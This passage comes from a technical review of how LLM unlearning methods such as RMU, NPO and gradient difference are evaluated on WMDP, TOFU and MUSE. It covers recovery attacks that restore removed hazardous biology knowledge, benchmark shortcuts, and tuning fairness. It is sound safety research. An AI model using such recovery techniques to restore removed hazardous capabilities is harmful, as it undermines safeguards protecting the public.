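Multiple-choice scoring takes whichever letter from A to D the model scores highest, even if the model would never write any of them. On one biology question, the original model correctly chose B, while the NPO and RMU models both chose D. When these two had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

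The NPO and RMU models reached the wrong letter in different ways. NPO brought the scores of all four letters close to zero and gave much higher scores to meaningless tokens. RMU kept the letter scores on roughly their old scale but changed their order. A multiple-choice test of forgetting can't distinguish these two effects, and the models' scores on hazardous knowledge differ by only one point.

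The team tested retained ability on written answers using IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. NPO scored far below RMU on these, although their averages on three multiple-choice tests were similar. MMLU, one of the three, separates the models by 14 points on its own, so the team goes too far in concluding that multiple-choice tests hide the damage.

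DPO compares better when the model has to write its answers than on multiple-choice questions. On multiple-choice questions, rejection-based methods such as DPO appear to forget less than the others, and DPO has no clear advantage over the divergence-driven methods on MMLU. When the model writes its answers, DPO forgets the most of the rejection-based methods, and it scores close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K. Some of this may come from the training data, because GPT-4o rewrote the forget text as questions and answers for the rejection-based methods.

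The prompt in the written test of forgetting still lists the four options and gives two examples of the answer format, so the model only has to write out an option. A separate language model then judges whether that answer implies the correct one. Gibberish doesn't, so it counts as perfect forgetting. Divergence-driven methods generally did best on both tests of forgetting, but part of their lead probably comes from damage to the model. IFEval and GSM8K are better at exposing this damage because a model that writes gibberish can't do well on them.

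### A stress test with published and retuned models

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027; released in August 2026) added two measures to WMDP. One is the highest accuracy reached by any of several recovery attempts. The other uses "boundary" questions, which are safe but close in subject to the hazardous ones. The paper compared RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad. OrthoGrad, a 2025 method, removes from each forgetting update the part that would affect a sample of the retain set.

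Diamant and colleagues used published weights where they could. For Zephyr-7B, RMU's weights came from its inventors, and those for NPO and SimNPO came from the laboratory that developed SimNPO. They also used published weights for ELM. For Llama-3-8B, they ran their own searches for RMU, NPO and SimNPO, and they tuned OrthoGrad on both models. They picked settings that sharply lowered hazardous accuracy with little loss in MMLU accuracy, but gave no formula for weighing the two. The RMU search covered the learning rate, the steering coefficient and a weight called $\alpha$, but not the layer.

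The table gives the biology results as percentages of correct answers. Guessing scores 25.

| Method | Llama, hazardous | Llama, after recovery | Llama, MMLU | Llama, boundary | Zephyr, hazardous | Zephyr, after recovery | Zephyr, MMLU | Zephyr, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
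| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

RMU, the oldest method here, resists recovery best on both models, and also on the cybersecurity questions. The Zephyr result is more convincing because the published RMU model also keeps nearly all of its MMLU score. However, that model loses about half of the boundary questions, which doesn't show up in its MMLU score.

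On Llama, RMU's low recovery score is much less informative. The biology model lost 20 points on MMLU and answered boundary questions no better than chance. The cybersecurity model scored 23% on MMLU, so it had almost nothing left to recover. Better settings probably exist, since RMU kept an MMLU score of 60% in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* at about the same level of forgetting on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Searching for new settings for an older method can evidently produce worse results than reusing good settings from earlier work.

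SimNPO doesn't clearly improve on NPO. On Llama, it forgets slightly more biology before any attack, but it reveals more after attacks and its MMLU score is 12 points lower. On Zephyr, SimNPO retains more but still answers 46% of the hazardous questions, compared with the 26% Fan and colleagues reported. The NPO and RMU scores closely match the earlier ones, so the published SimNPO weights may come from a different run. SimNPO's recovery score on Zephyr also understates how much knowledge can be recovered, because it excludes direct questions, which revealed more than any of the attacks.

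The boundary scores are approximate. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 questions for each subject, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt began with a few other boundary questions and their answers, ELM's Zephyr model rose from 28% to 93% on the biology set. The other four methods fell to 25%, including SimNPO, which had scored 67% without the examples. A low boundary score therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the safe knowledge, and users may not get reliable answers even from a model that scores high.

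This comparison omits gradient difference, so it doesn't show how the simplest baseline performs. NPO is the only simple method tested, and it performs much worse than RMU.

### Gains from changing the optimizer

A method can also improve without any change to its loss. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient difference and NPO on MUSE with several optimizers, the procedures that turn a loss into weight updates, to see which made forgetting last after compression or retraining. Less precise optimizers often did better than Adam, the usual choice.

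One such optimizer keeps only the sign of each update and discards its size. Another, called zeroth-order, never computes a gradient. It shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction $u_i$, then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses. With $q$ directions and a shift of size $\mu$, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\mu u_i)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i.$$

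This lowers the average loss over a small neighbourhood of $\theta$, not just the loss at $\theta$. Training therefore tends towards weights where the forgetting survives the small changes that compression and light retraining produce. In the experiments, the method withstood both very well, but it removed less hazardous knowledge to begin with and preserved less of the model's other knowledge.

Lang and colleagues alternated blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps, ending on a zeroth-order block. With both losses, models trained with this hybrid forgot the books in MUSE at least as well as models trained with Adam, and their forgetting survived compression or 100 steps of retraining much better. The hybrid also beat SAM, the optimizer-based protection in NPO+SAM. Earlier work had used Sophia, a second-order optimizer, to improve forgetting, but in a test with NPO, forgetting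 with Sophia survived compression worst.

The hybrid usually cost some general ability. The table gives the average score on three tests of common sense, truthfulness and science.

| Benchmark and loss | Before unlearning | Adam | SAM | Zeroth-order | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE Books, gradient difference | 36.2 | 32.6 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 30.1 |
| MUSE Books, NPO | 36.2 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 32.9 | 25.2 |
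| MUSE News, gradient difference | 41.9 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| MUSE News, NPO | 41.9 | 38.8 | 32.7 | 37.0 | 37.3 |
| WMDP, RMU | 53.3 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| WMDP, NPO | 53.3 | 33.1 | 26.7 | 41.1 | 35.9 |

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (ICLR 2026) changed the training setup as well as the optimizer. In the books experiments, both Adam and the hybrid had retain weights of 1, 10, 20 and 50 to choose from, but Adam ran for one epoch at learning rates up to $10^{-5}$, while the hybrid ran for 1,000 steps at rates up to $5\times10^{-5}$. Lang and colleagues then kept whichever of the hybrid's ten checkpoints retained the most. They also cite evidence that higher learning rates help forgetting survive compression. Some of the hybrid's gain may therefore come from longer training at higher learning rates.

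Lang and colleagues did not run gradient difference on WMDP, so their evidence on that method comes only from MUSE. On WMDP, the hybrid optimizer again made hazardous biology knowledge harder to recover with both NPO and RMU. Retained ability still depended far more on the loss than on the optimizer. Switching NPO from Adam to the hybrid raised its general score by 3 points, but RMU with Adam scored 20 points higher than NPO.

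## What a result must show to count as progress

It is often unclear, as with the hybrid optimizer, whether a method scores better because of its new idea or because of how the researchers trained it. Beating a baseline is evidence of an advance only if the researchers have ruled out the other likely explanations. They need to tune both methods with comparable effort, choose settings on data that isn't used for the final score, repeat the runs and use more than one benchmark. They also need to show that the gain disappears without the new idea and that the score measures forgetting.

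### Comparable searches

Suppose methods A and B are equally good. For both, scores across configurations follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Researchers try 27 configurations of A and report the best, but run B once, at a default setting.

B's expected score is $\mu$. For A, let $\Phi(x)$ be the chance that one configuration scores below $\mu + x\sigma$. The chance that all 27 do is $\Phi(x)^{27}$. Differentiating this gives the density of the best score, so A's expected lead is

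$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\cdot 27\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,dx \approx 2.00\,\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. A leads by two standard deviations with no real difference between the methods. It also wins almost every time. The 28 scores are equally likely to be the highest, and 27 of them belong to A, so A wins with probability 27/28, or 96%.

| Configurations tried | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 50 |
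|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score above the mean, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The first few trials matter most. Trying three configurations instead of one adds 0.85 standard deviations, while trying 27 instead of nine adds only 0.51. Most of the unfairness therefore comes from not tuning the baseline at all.

The calculation assumes that B's default is a typical configuration. A default tuned on a similar benchmark would narrow the gap, and one from a very different model could widen it. The calculation also assumes that the 27 scores are independent, although neighbouring learning rates tend to give similar results. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the lead would fall to 1.41 standard deviations. Finally, unlearning scores are often far from normally distributed because many settings fail completely.

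Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, trained a model that accepts images and text to say "I don't know" about certain fruits. Of the four learning rates they tried, only the highest worked, and the other three had essentially no effect after eight epochs. A baseline given one of these rates at random would have had a one in four chance of working.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the winner can depend on which settings are chosen. Chew and colleagues ran RMU and KL, a close relative of gradient difference, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They scored each method by its accuracy on retained concepts minus its accuracy on forgotten ones. At a shared learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL seemed not to work. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL won by a wide margin.

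They then built a benchmark, GEMMU, from 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and ran a separate search for each of nine methods. The table shows six of these methods. Each figure is the average of six test scores, one for each of three question types with and without a picture. SCRUB, from 2023, trains the model so that its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy on the forget set and match them on the retain set. MANU, from 2025, prunes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

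| Method | LLaVA, forget (lower is better) | LLaVA, retain (higher) | LLaVA, rank of nine | Qwen3-VL, forget (lower) | Qwen3-VL, retain (higher) | Qwen3-VL, rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 56.8 | – | 73.0 | 71.5 | – |
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 1 | 7.6 | 61.2 | 2 |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 4 | 16.4 | 75.4 | 1 |
| KL | 23.6 | 57.6 | 3 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 7 |
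| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 5 | 38.0 | 69.4 | 4 |
| MANU | 42.0 | 46.2 | 6 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 5 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | 9 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 9 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that simple methods win. Gradient difference does beat MANU, which had beaten it on an earlier benchmark. But in one format, multiple-choice questions with a picture, gradient difference also cut accuracy on retained concepts from 72% to 48% on LLaVA and from 87% to 57% on Qwen. This drop doesn't show in the averages because training on the retain set raised some of the other scores above the original model's.

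The results of separate searches also depend on the ranges searched. On LLaVA, the best learning rate for KL was $5\times10^{-5}$, the highest available. On Qwen, the range ended at $2\times10^{-5}$, the search again chose the top value, and the model forgot almost nothing. KL's seventh place may therefore reflect the range more than the method. NPO's last place is also doubtful, because the description of NPO mentions no retain term, and NPO badly damaged retained knowledge on both models, as one would expect without that term.

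### Choosing and scoring on separate data

The best of many trials usually owes something to luck. Suppose a share $s$ of the variance in scores is chance and the rest reflects real differences between configurations. If both parts are normal, the best guess about a configuration's true quality is

$$\mu + (1-s)(\text{score}-\mu).$$

With $s = 0.25$, a winning method that scored two standard deviations above the mean should score only 1.5 standard deviations above it on a fresh test. New test questions remove luck due to the original questions, while retraining with new random seeds removes luck due to the original training run.

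Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, chose checkpoints and scored them on the same questions. They compared ten methods on invented people with portraits, training 150 configurations, from 3 for plain gradient ascent to 27 each for NPO, RMU and two others. For each method, they picked the checkpoint with the best average of forgetting and utility and reported those scores. They acknowledge that the results may be optimistic and say that small differences should be treated only as descriptive.

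Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tied for first place with 0.647. MIP-Editor is a 2026 method for multimodal models that edits only the chains of neurons most involved in the target knowledge. It was tried in 27 configurations and gradient difference in only 9, so if the two were equally good, MIP-Editor should have come out half a standard deviation ahead under the normal model. The difference in search size therefore can't explain why the simple method did so well.

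Chew and colleagues chose settings without using the test questions. With only five training pictures per concept, they had too few for a separate validation set, so they selected on the training examples and tested with different pictures of the same concepts and reworded questions. This leaves a weaker bias than selecting on the test questions, because a configuration that merely memorizes which pictures to refuse can still be selected. The final test would then reveal the memorization, but a better configuration may already have been discarded.

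### Repeated runs

They also ran everything with a single random seed, so nobody can tell how much of a gap between two methods would survive a second run. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap. If one run has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma_{\text{run}}\sqrt{2/n}$. For a lead $d$ to be at least twice that,

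$$n \ge \frac{8\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{d^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.03, three runs per method are enough to distinguish a lead of 0.05 from noise, but a lead of 0.01, like SimNPO's over RMU in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, needs 72 runs per method. Noise can't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one on LLaVA, where gradient difference has a 61-point margin between retained and forgotten knowledge and NPO has a margin of zero.

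Researchers should rerun the winning configuration with new seeds, because averaging only the results from the search seeds would still include any luck that helped it win.

### More than one benchmark

The two multimodal studies have six methods in common. Gradient difference ranks first of the six on every model tested in both studies. NPO ranks third in the study by Chen and colleagues and last in the one by Chew and colleagues, so either study alone would have made NPO's rank look more settled than it is.

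A second benchmark adds the most evidence when it differs in kind from the first. TOFU and Chen and colleagues' tests on invented people both use knowledge planted by fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues compared planted with pretrained knowledge, using matched sets of real and invented faces and landmarks. With identical NPO settings, planted knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly.

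They offer a theoretical reason as well. Planted knowledge always has a solution that costs nothing, which is to return to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier point. Suppose forgetting requires the score on the target to fall by $\gamma$, and moving the weights by one unit can lower that score by at most $K$. The weights must then move at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that a move of length $d$ costs at least $\frac{c}{2}d^2$ in retained knowledge and wins back at most $\varepsilon d$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the loss of retained knowledge is at least

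$$\frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\right)^2 - \varepsilon\,\frac{\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

The proof depends mostly on the quadratic cost, which Chew and colleagues call a strong assumption. It comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it implies that any large enough change to the weights harms other knowledge. Chew and colleagues' measurements are better evidence than the proof, and they agree with the earlier finding that gradient difference can do worse than NPO on TOFU and better on real people.

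### An ablation with its own search

An ablation removes one component from a method to see how much that component contributed. Researchers usually keep the learning rate, retain weight and other settings they chose for the complete method. Removing the component then makes two changes at once, because the reduced method also runs with settings chosen for a different method.

Suppose a loss with a new term scores 0.70. Without the term, it scores 0.45 at the same hyperparameters and 0.66 after they are tuned again. The usual ablation keeps the hyperparameters fixed, so the term appears to add 0.25. But 0.21 of that comes from hyperparameters that don't suit the loss without the term, and only 0.04 comes from the term itself.

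Many unlearning losses have one setting that can switch the new idea off, as a $\beta$ near zero does in NPO, which makes a fair baseline easy to run. The right comparison keeps the idea switched off and tunes every other setting. The baseline should also get whatever else came with the new method, such as better retain data or more epochs.

### Whether the score measures forgetting

These precautions are useless if the score doesn't distinguish a model trained on the forget set from one that wasn't. The simplest check is to put the original and retrained models in the same table as the methods. Chen and colleagues did this, and the result casts doubt on the tie for first place. The last two columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures, excluding the celebrities in the retain set.

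| Model or method | Overall | Forgetting | Utility | Forget set, multiple choice | Retain set, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.421 | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Retrained model | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.444 | 36.7% | 41.5% |
| Gradient difference | 0.647 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| MIP-Editor | 0.647 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 40.8% | 25.3% |
| RMU | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.428 | 31.4% | 27.0% |
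| NPO | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.382 | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| KL | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.391 | 37.1% | 31.7% |

The forgetting scores of the original and retrained models differed by only 0.009. The original model answered 39% of the multiple-choice questions about the forget set correctly, and a model that never saw these people answered 37% correctly, so there was hardly any measurable knowledge to remove. After gradient difference, the model no longer answered such questions correctly about either forgotten or retained people. After MIP-Editor, it answered slightly more of the forget questions correctly than the original model did. Neither result looks like selective forgetting, so the tie is poor evidence for either the simple method or the new one.

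A model with no unlearning applied scores 0.622 overall, higher than KL, plain gradient ascent and one other method. This is partly because a third of the overall score rewards resistance to attacks, which a ruined model also has. Gradient ascent has the best resistance, 0.881, but a utility of only 0.066.

Chen and colleagues tested their metrics separately. They trained some models with the target knowledge and some without it, then calculated how often each metric was higher for a model with the knowledge than for one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.60, fill-in-the-blank accuracy scored 0.63, and BLEU, which measures word overlap with the true answer, scored 0.91. BLEU was also the most reliable of the 13 metrics overall, but it isn't part of the forgetting score.

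A model can also seem to have forgotten something when questions are in one format, yet still answer correctly in another. On Qwen, RMU lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts to be forgotten from 89% to 2% when the question came with a picture. When the question named the concept in words, accuracy stayed at 84%. Testing only with pictures would have suggested almost perfect unlearning, although the model had merely stopped connecting the pictures with what it knew.

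### Small changes to popular benchmarks

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that the standard text benchmarks have similar gaps. They reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. They then changed some of those questions in ways that required no jailbreak or access to the weights.

One test on TOFU combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten data invents an answer to the first and gets the second right. The DPO baseline tended to refuse both. So did ECO, a newer method that uses a classifier to spot forget questions, although it sometimes answered both correctly, revealing what it was meant to forget. Both methods did much worse on the retained question than when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent, the crudest method, scored about the same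 either way, though its scores were lower to begin with. This consistency was its only advantage, and it doesn't show up when the questions are asked separately, as they usually are.

For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues took the MMLU questions that measure retained knowledge and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the forget texts. The original model generally did better after the change, but RMU's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to nearly random. RMU+LAT, a later version with adversarial training, scored below chance in every category. RMU keeps more general knowledge than its rivals in most comparisons on WMDP, and the main evidence is its MMLU score. The swap shows that this knowledge can become unusable when a single term from the forgotten subject appears. Thaker and colleagues didn't test NPO or gradient difference this way, so RMU could still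 be the best of these methods.

Their other examples show how easily a method can fit the test instead of the task. The name search from the guardrail study does even better on TOFU when it checks the question as well as the answer. It then makes no errors on the two smaller tasks. On the largest, it catches 99.7% of the forget questions, missing one answer that gives only a surname, and makes no errors on the retain set. The first version of ECO did well on WMDP because its classifier had learned to look for the word "college" in a line that the testing software puts before every question to name its subject. The word appeared often in the retained subjects and never in the hazardous ones. Without that line, the classifier got 37% of the questions right, worse than random guessing.

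Either a new method or a baseline may win on such a test because of a cue like this. Careful tuning doesn't prevent this and can make it worse, since every extra trial is another chance to fit the test's peculiarities. Thaker and colleagues recommend held-out questions in formats the developers haven't seen, a precisely defined forget set, membership tests, and a statement of what an attacker can do. They would ultimately prefer formal guarantees, but most methods that offer them work only for simpler or fine-tuned models.

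### Forgetting from 5% of the forget set

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found another sign that the tests are too easy. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. They ran RMU and NPO on random samples of the forget sets in WMDP and MUSE, and a 5% sample was usually enough. The table gives Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy on hazardous questions, with the standard deviation over five random samples.

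| Method and subject | Original model | Whole forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.7 | 30.5 | 28.0 ± 1.8 |
| NPO, biology | 64.7 | 25.9 | 27.5 ± 1.2 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.7 ± 0.8 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 31.8 | 32.8 ± 4.2 |

MMLU scores stayed within a point of those from unlearning with the whole forget set, except that NPO's rose by two points on biology. Three methods of choosing the sample that were more elaborate than random selection did not beat it by more than the normal variation between samples.

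The small samples needed more training. RMU normally makes one pass through the forget set, but with 1% of the data it took over 70 passes to match the results from the full set. If Pal and colleagues had kept the usual single pass, they would have concluded that a small sample doesn't work.

To find out why so little data is enough, they had a language model pick out the words most closely tied to the hazardous subject and unlearned only those. This achieved most of the effect. They suspect the forget examples overlap so much that a few can represent the rest.

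For a subject like biological weapons, this is partly good news, because nobody can list every dangerous document and forgetting ought to spread from examples to the whole subject. But it limits what the benchmark can show about a method. A method that removes knowledge thoroughly and one that reacts to a few dozen keywords can both end up near 25%, where the benchmark can't distinguish them. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO models on unrelated tasks and found that some of those unlearned from a small sample recovered hazardous knowledge faster than those unlearned from the whole set, despite similar benchmark scores beforehand.

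The number of runs needed also depends on how much scores vary between samples. By the formula above, confirming a two-point lead takes seven runs of each method if the standard deviation is 1.8 points, and 36 if it is 4.2. Runs on the whole forget set may vary less, since part of this variation comes from which examples were drawn. The benchmark can still separate methods by how much general knowledge they keep (RMU leads NPO by five points on biology) and by how well their forgetting survives attacks.

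### Audits in other fields

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have retuned old baselines and found that much of the reported progress disappeared. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used large automatic searches to tune the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, and several more recent designs. The LSTM predicted text better than the newer designs. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic and colleagues, 2018) compared variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original version from 2014.

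In metric learning, a model learns to place similar images close together. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) that many studies had used stronger networks for the new method than for the baselines, or had picked the best checkpoint on the test set. When they compared methods under equal conditions, loss functions from more than a decade of research were at most marginally better than the oldest ones.

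Unlearning methods have not performed equally well in tuned comparisons. Yüce and colleagues gave gradient difference 50 tuning trials on TOFU, and it still scored 22, compared with 86 for RMU.

Tuning also works differently in unlearning than in language modeling. A language model that predicts unseen text better is a better model, so more search on a validation set helps. An unlearning score combines forgetting with retention, and the best configuration depends on how much each counts. A method can also overshoot the target for forgetting, so a longer search for low scores on the forget set can find a worse model, as it did for gradient difference under the selection rule Dorna and colleagues used.

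Someone training a language model can use a validation set to choose settings in practice, but someone who receives a deletion request usually has no such guide and may have to get the settings right the first time. A score after 27 trials with full information shows what a method can do, which may be far from the result that person will get.

### The case for ideas that have not won

This last difference also supports an objection to requiring new methods to beat simple baselines when both are tuned. If two methods have the same best score but one reaches it with almost any reasonable setting, that one is better for real unlearning requests, but a table of best scores would show a tie. Researchers can fix this by reporting the expected best score after one, three, nine and 27 trials, which they can calculate from a search they have already run.

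A broader objection is that new ideas start at a disadvantage. Researchers have learned over years of use which settings suit gradient difference, while the inventors of a new loss may not yet know which settings matter. Diffusion models, now a standard way of generating images, date from 2015 and took about five years to match the best adversarial networks, so researchers who required them to beat well-tuned alternatives in 2016 would have rejected them.

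An idea can also be useful for what it explains. NPO's early win on TOFU was weak evidence, but Zhang and colleagues also explained why gradient ascent collapses, and SimNPO and several later losses build on that explanation. The explanation didn't depend on how NPO ranked against other methods. A paper with an idea of this kind can present the mechanism and the conditions under which it should help, and claim to outperform older methods only after somebody has tuned them.

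## Why new methods outnumber consistent comparisons

Few unlearning methods ever go through a tuned comparison. The October 2025 survey by Qiu and colleagues covers more than 180 papers, while two of the broadest comparisons from that year tested eight and twelve methods. Some of the surveyed papers propose only a benchmark or a metric, but even if just half propose a method, a comparison of twelve covers only about 13% of those methods.

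The two comparisons also use different benchmarks and mostly different methods. Dorna and colleagues ranked their eight methods on TOFU, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* ranked its twelve on hazardous biology. Of the fifteen methods covered, five appear in both: gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and DPO with refusals. Because the benchmarks differ, no single ranking contains all fifteen.

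Five of the newest methods date from 2026, and none of the five papers introducing them compares any two of them. Three are ATWU, PINT and the energy-based method of Yang and colleagues. The fourth, from *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains the model to give a prepared safe answer and allows only weight changes that barely affect its processing of retain-set text. The fifth, from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a classifier can't trace back to the forget set. Some of the papers appeared within weeks of each other, so their researchers often had no chance to compare the methods.

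### Separate code for each benchmark

Until recently, much of the code for unlearning methods was tied to particular benchmarks. Dorna and colleagues found that NPO had one formula in the code for TOFU and another in the code for MUSE. RMU's original code was written only for WMDP, and UNDIAL had no implementation for any of the three benchmarks. Metrics were also split between benchmarks. For example, the membership test that came with MUSE wasn't available for TOFU.

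Researchers who wanted to use RMU as a baseline on TOFU therefore had to port it and guess a suitable layer and steering coefficient. It was easier to leave RMU out or keep settings meant for another model, and either choice meant comparing the new method with weaker baselines. When Yüce and colleagues tuned RMU on TOFU, it was one of the strongest methods.

This cause has become less important. The OpenUnlearning library, which Dorna and colleagues released in March 2025, now runs nine methods on all three benchmarks. But some papers that use it still include weak baselines.

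### What tuning costs

In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long tuning takes. On Llama-3.2-1B, with 20 TOFU authors to forget, one run of gradient difference took 10 minutes and one run of NPO took 20. Scoring a finished model on all their metrics took less than 3 minutes, and extraction strength (ES) alone took 3 seconds. They ran each of seven methods seven times on each of six models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Their figures for these 294 runs add up to about 152 GPU-hours, or a little over six days on one GPU.

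Most research groups could manage that, so a lack of resources alone can't explain why a paper would leave a handful of baselines untuned on TOFU. Sometimes the new method uses more compute than tuning the baselines would. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, Lu and colleagues' method took 471 seconds and gradient difference took 55, so one run of the new method takes enough time for eight tuning trials of gradient difference.

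The computation required is a better explanation for the lack of broad comparisons. OpenUnlearning supports nine methods, six model families and five datasets. Trying 27 configurations for every combination, with one seed each, would take 7,290 runs. Many of these would be slower than runs on TOFU. Yang and colleagues used 13 GPU-hours to run and evaluate NPO six times on the books in MUSE.

Presenting a new method takes far fewer runs than comparing methods consistently. If tuning each method takes 27 trials, researchers need 34 runs to tune a new method and compare it with seven baselines at default settings, but 216 to tune all eight methods equally.

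In ordinary training, a falling loss usually means a better model, but in the unlearning runs that Yang and colleagues examined, the training loss moved steadily in one direction while the test scores first improved and then got worse. Researchers therefore have to score finished models to find out which settings work. The best settings also transferred poorly, and moving to another model or dataset took about six more runs.

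Scoring can cost more than training when a language model judges the answers. Yüce and colleagues estimate that one full evaluation costs about $180. Judging all 50 trials of a single method would have cost about $9,000, so they used a cheaper score for the search.

### How default settings produce a large win

Ju and colleagues compared their method with five others, which they ran with the settings recommended in the original papers or the defaults in OpenUnlearning. This is common practice and they state it openly, but the baselines did very badly. On WMDP biology, gradient ascent and gradient difference have the same scores to four decimal places on all three measures, which would happen if both models had collapsed and chose the same letter for every question.

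The RMU result is the easiest to check because RMU's inventors published a model built on the same base, Zephyr-7B, and Diamant and colleagues later scored that model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP biology and MMLU.

| Model | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, published weights | 31.7 | 57.6 |
| RMU, run by Yang and colleagues | 25.6 | 49.4 |
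| RMU, run by Ju and colleagues | 24.7 | 23.0 |
| New method of Ju and colleagues | 27.3 | 56.5 |

Ju and colleagues' method keeps 34 more points of MMLU than their own run of RMU does. Compared with the published RMU model, it keeps one point less and forgets roughly four points more, which may still be an improvement, but a far smaller one.

The same thing happened on TOFU with 20 authors to forget. Ju and colleagues report a model utility of zero for both gradient difference and RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang and colleagues ran both methods on the same task and base model. They report the harmonic mean $h$ of model utility $u$ and ES on the retain set. Since ES can't exceed 1,

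$$u \ge \frac{h}{2-h}.$$

With $h = 0.536$ for gradient difference and $0.671$ for RMU, utility must have been at least 0.37 and 0.50, respectively. Both teams took gradient difference from OpenUnlearning, so their results probably differ because of the settings. Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen theirs through a search. Five of their baselines match the scores of the tuned models in *UnlearningSoup* to within rounding, so the two papers evidently used the same models.

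### More combinations than anyone can test

A new method can also come from combining parts of old ones. Qiu and colleagues distinguish methods by whether the training objective acts on text, output probabilities or internal activations, and by whether training changes the whole model, part of it or newly added weights. They note that these two choices can be combined flexibly. This gives nine families of methods, and methods within a family can still differ in their loss and retain weight.

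Ju and colleagues describe their method as a coupling of three existing components: prepared answers, suppression of the old answer and protected directions in the model. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines a search engine that looks up relevant items to forget with a small adapter that rewrites any answer revealing them. Such combinations can be useful, but the number of possible combinations multiplies as components are added, and each combination needs its own tuning before anyone can compare it fairly.

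Papers also introduce new scores. Ju and colleagues added a measure of how closely an answer matches a prepared safe answer, although only their method and one baseline are trained on such answers. *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* each introduce their own summary scores. Some new measures expose real weaknesses. Kim and colleagues asked about TOFU authors indirectly, without naming them, and found that RMU reduced leakage by only 6.7%, compared with 69.2% for their own system.

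With enough scores, however, a method will probably win somewhere. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its seven rivals and a paper reports ten independent scores. The chance that the new method comes first on at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.74.$$

Real scores are correlated, which lowers the figure, but researchers can also choose which scores to emphasize.

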